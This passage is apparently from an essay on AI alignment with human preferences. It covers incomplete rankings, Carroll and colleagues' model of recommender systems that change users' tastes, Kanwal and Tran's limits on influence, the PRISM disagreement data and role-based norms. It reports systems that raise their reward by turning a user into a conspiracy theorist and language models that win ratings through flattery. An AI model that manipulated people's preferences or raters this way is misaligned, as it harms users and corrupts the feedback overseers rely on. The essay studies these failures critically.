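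A richer model can at least leave the question open. One option is to give staying a range, such as $30,000 to $70,000 a year, instead of a single number. The machine then ranks the move above staying only if the move pays more than $70,000, and below it only if the move pays less than $30,000. Another option is to keep a separate score for each value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person judges the options by each value, weighs the values against each other where she is willing to, and then chooses. They accept that a single reward function is good enough for decisions like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people trade quality against cost without much trouble.

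#### Does a rational agent have to rank everything?

Decision theorists have long argued that a rational agent must have complete preferences, because otherwise others could exploit it. Suppose a woman has a job offer at $52,000 a year. She has no preference between taking it and staying where she is, so she agrees to swap the offer for staying. She also has no preference between staying and the same offer at $50,000, so she agrees to swap again. The two swaps have left her with the same offer at $2,000 a year less.

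Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt a reply that other philosophers have worked out. Someone offered these swaps can make it a rule to refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up $52,000 in the first swap, so she refuses $50,000 in the second and doesn't end up with something she ranks below what she gave up. If this reply works, rationality doesn't require an AI system to rank every option, and designers are free to build systems that don't.

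This could make an assistant safer. Suppose an assistant earns 8 points for an hour of helping with crosswords and 5 for an hour of helping with tax returns. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to talk the user out of doing her taxes. It would not have this reason if it ranked the different ways of doing a tax return but had no preference between tax returns and crosswords. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it remains unclear how to build such assistants at scale.

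### When the person changes

In the doughnut shop example, the walker's tastes stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose tastes change and machines that can change them. In their model, a person's reward function can be different at every step, and the machine's actions partly determine what it becomes.

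In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and gives the first one −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. The best course of action depends on which Bob does the scoring. These are the totals over ten steps, if doing nothing scores 0 with the old Bob:

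| Whose scores count | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

In the second row, the system loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at every step, so it comes out ahead from the third step on. It gets a high score by changing Bob, and he is sincerely pleased with the result.

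Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble the last two rows. A recommender system that learns from clicks counts each click as the user makes it, so her current self scores each recommendation. In RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading it, which is closer to letting the final self score everything. A language model can then get higher ratings by winning the rater over, for instance with flattery.

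Counting only the earlier self's preferences can also fail, though it looks safer. If the system learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and pull him back if he changes his mind. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but can't stand it once he is one. A system that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write, and he will be unhappy at every step.

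Making the system less far-sighted doesn't always help either. A system that looks only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob under the scoring in the second row, since the first step loses 100 points. But it would choose clickbait, which pleases a user now and loses her trust later. A system that looked further ahead would take that loss into account.

We can't decide from the numbers alone which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the system shows Bob opera, which he dislikes until he has heard some and then loves. Many people would now side with the later Bob.

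Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The most cautious lets the system act only if every self the person might become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects every possible Bob but leaves the system with nothing it may do, so it would also keep the opera from Bob. Each of the eight rules either permits harmful influence in some example or forbids nearly everything.

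The examples are tiny and prove only that such failures can happen. But Carroll and colleagues gave the machine complete knowledge of the person's reward functions and how they change, so better inference would not have prevented the failures. They take some comfort in the fact that people who haven't solved this problem still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Limits on how far a machine may change someone

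Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that a machine can't avoid influencing what people want, because people form many of their preferences while using things. They cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had been unsure beforehand. They also divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and their most general values.

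On their proposal, a machine tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set the layers against each other, for example by feeding a want that undermines a goal.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person doesn't regret the result when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it doesn't shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
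- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

For the third limit, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the machine's policy with what they would be under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. With d for the distance between the two at a given step:

sum of d over all steps ≤ B, and d ≤ δ at each step

B is the total change they would allow, and δ is the most they would allow at any one time.

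Bob's case is a good test of these limits. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect him, because the later Bob is glad of the change. Epistemic integrity protects him, provided somebody has established that the theories are false. It wouldn't protect him from a feed that gradually left him unable to enjoy anything longer than a short clip, since that could happen without his believing anything false about the clips. He would then have to rely mainly on bounded influence, and how well that protects him depends entirely on the choice of B, δ and the baseline.

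Kanwal and Tran leave those choices open. They suggest that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for an addict, whose preferences may need to change a lot. They report no experiments. Their proposal breaks the question of which self counts into smaller ones, such as how much a video feed should be allowed to change a teenager's attention span in a year. Somebody still has to answer these, but regulators and parents could at least debate a specific number.

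### People who disagree with each other

Kirk argues in a 2024 talk, *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, that researchers made early progress by assuming a single user with stable preferences, and now need more realistic models of conflicts between people and within one person. An example of the second kind is a user whose stated wishes about how sociable a chatbot should be conflict with how she uses it.

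The evidence on the first kind of conflict comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected in late 2023. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, answered questions about their backgrounds and values and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

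People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. One model came seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another came seven places higher among those in Africa. In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

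Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. The population as a whole tended to be happier with a model chosen by 100 white Americans than with one chosen by a representative group of 100, but people who weren't white were worse off.

The participants all spoke English and did online tasks for pay, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The models' answers were capped at about 50 words. These limits make the exact rankings unreliable, but a more diverse sample would probably have disagreed more.

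Disagreement doesn't show that preferences are the wrong thing to satisfy, since each participant may know exactly what she wants. It is a problem for combining them. The usual argument for adding preferences up is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone maximises expected utility, the machine does too, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

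U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem requires a number from each person, and the woman deciding whether to emigrate can't provide one. It also leaves the weights unspecified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a rater's answer may not measure her utility. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories, most will say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether the model should write out the stories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

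### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each system meet the standards of its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It informs her about a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on her behalf.

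A good assistant would tell the emigrant what she could earn, which rights she would lose and whether she could come back. It would then leave the decision to her rather than putting a monetary value on her freedom. It also wouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to get better ratings from him later.

Developers already do something like this, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually follow instructions to judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying which they personally want. The reward model therefore learns an approximation of a standard, whatever its developers call it.

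Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards, and each of them to receive a justification she couldn't reasonably reject. They expect people to agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This seems likely, since people with very different aims share traffic laws. Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Predicting those norms requires a model of people, and a designer whose model is wrong could impose a rule that nobody accepts.

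### The case for keeping preferences

One advantage of preferences is that researchers can measure them. They can collect a thousand comparisons, train a reward model on most of them and check how well it predicts the rest. PRISM could reveal disagreement only because it recorded what each person preferred. A norm such as "be a good assistant" is harder to test, and in practice developers would test it by asking raters which of two answers meets it better. Those raters can make the same systematic mistakes as any others, so developers would still have to model human error.

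Relying on preferences also limits paternalism. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant that satisfies her current preference will order it. A good assistant should respect both the values behind her first request and her freedom to change her mind, and here the two conflict. If its developer decides that her health comes first, the assistant will refuse her order, and the developer can say that this is for her own good. Kirk and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that people may prefer things that harm them, such as a chatbot that acts too much like a person.

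Whoever writes the norms has to justify them to somebody. If the justification is that people would accept them, then people's preferences about norms still decide the matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can fairly reply that accepting a rule for reasons one could defend to others is different from simply liking it. But a developer who asks the public about a draft rule usually won't be able to tell whether an answer expresses that kind of acceptance or simple liking.

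These arguments show more convincingly that a machine needs evidence of preferences than that it should always satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn what its user prefers, since it can't otherwise book her a flight. The remaining dispute is over whether her preference or the norm should prevail when the two conflict. Her preference should almost always prevail when the assistant is booking a flight. The case for following the norm is stronger when satisfying her preference would burden other people, or when the machine helped to create that preference.

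### What a better human model could fix

Better models of people can help most with the complaint that people make mistakes when acting on their preferences. Even there, a designer has to make a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake.

When people disagree, a better model can keep track of who wants what, and PRISM links each rating to a person for this purpose. Such a model would let a chatbot adapt to each user. When one decision has to serve everyone, as when a developer sets a single rule on copyrighted stories, the model can predict who will be unhappy but not whose unhappiness should count for more.

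When a person can't rank some options, a model with ranges or separate scores would stop the machine from inventing a single number for each. The machine would then detect that it has no ranking to act on, and would need a rule for that situation. "Explain the options and let her choose" is a good rule, and it is the kind of norm Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

A better model of a person helps least when the machine can change that person. Carroll and colleagues gave their machine a perfect model, but that did not settle whether it should satisfy the preferences of the earlier or the later Bob. More accurate psychology could make matters worse, because a system that can predict exactly how Bob will react to each video is also better able to turn him into someone who is easy to please.
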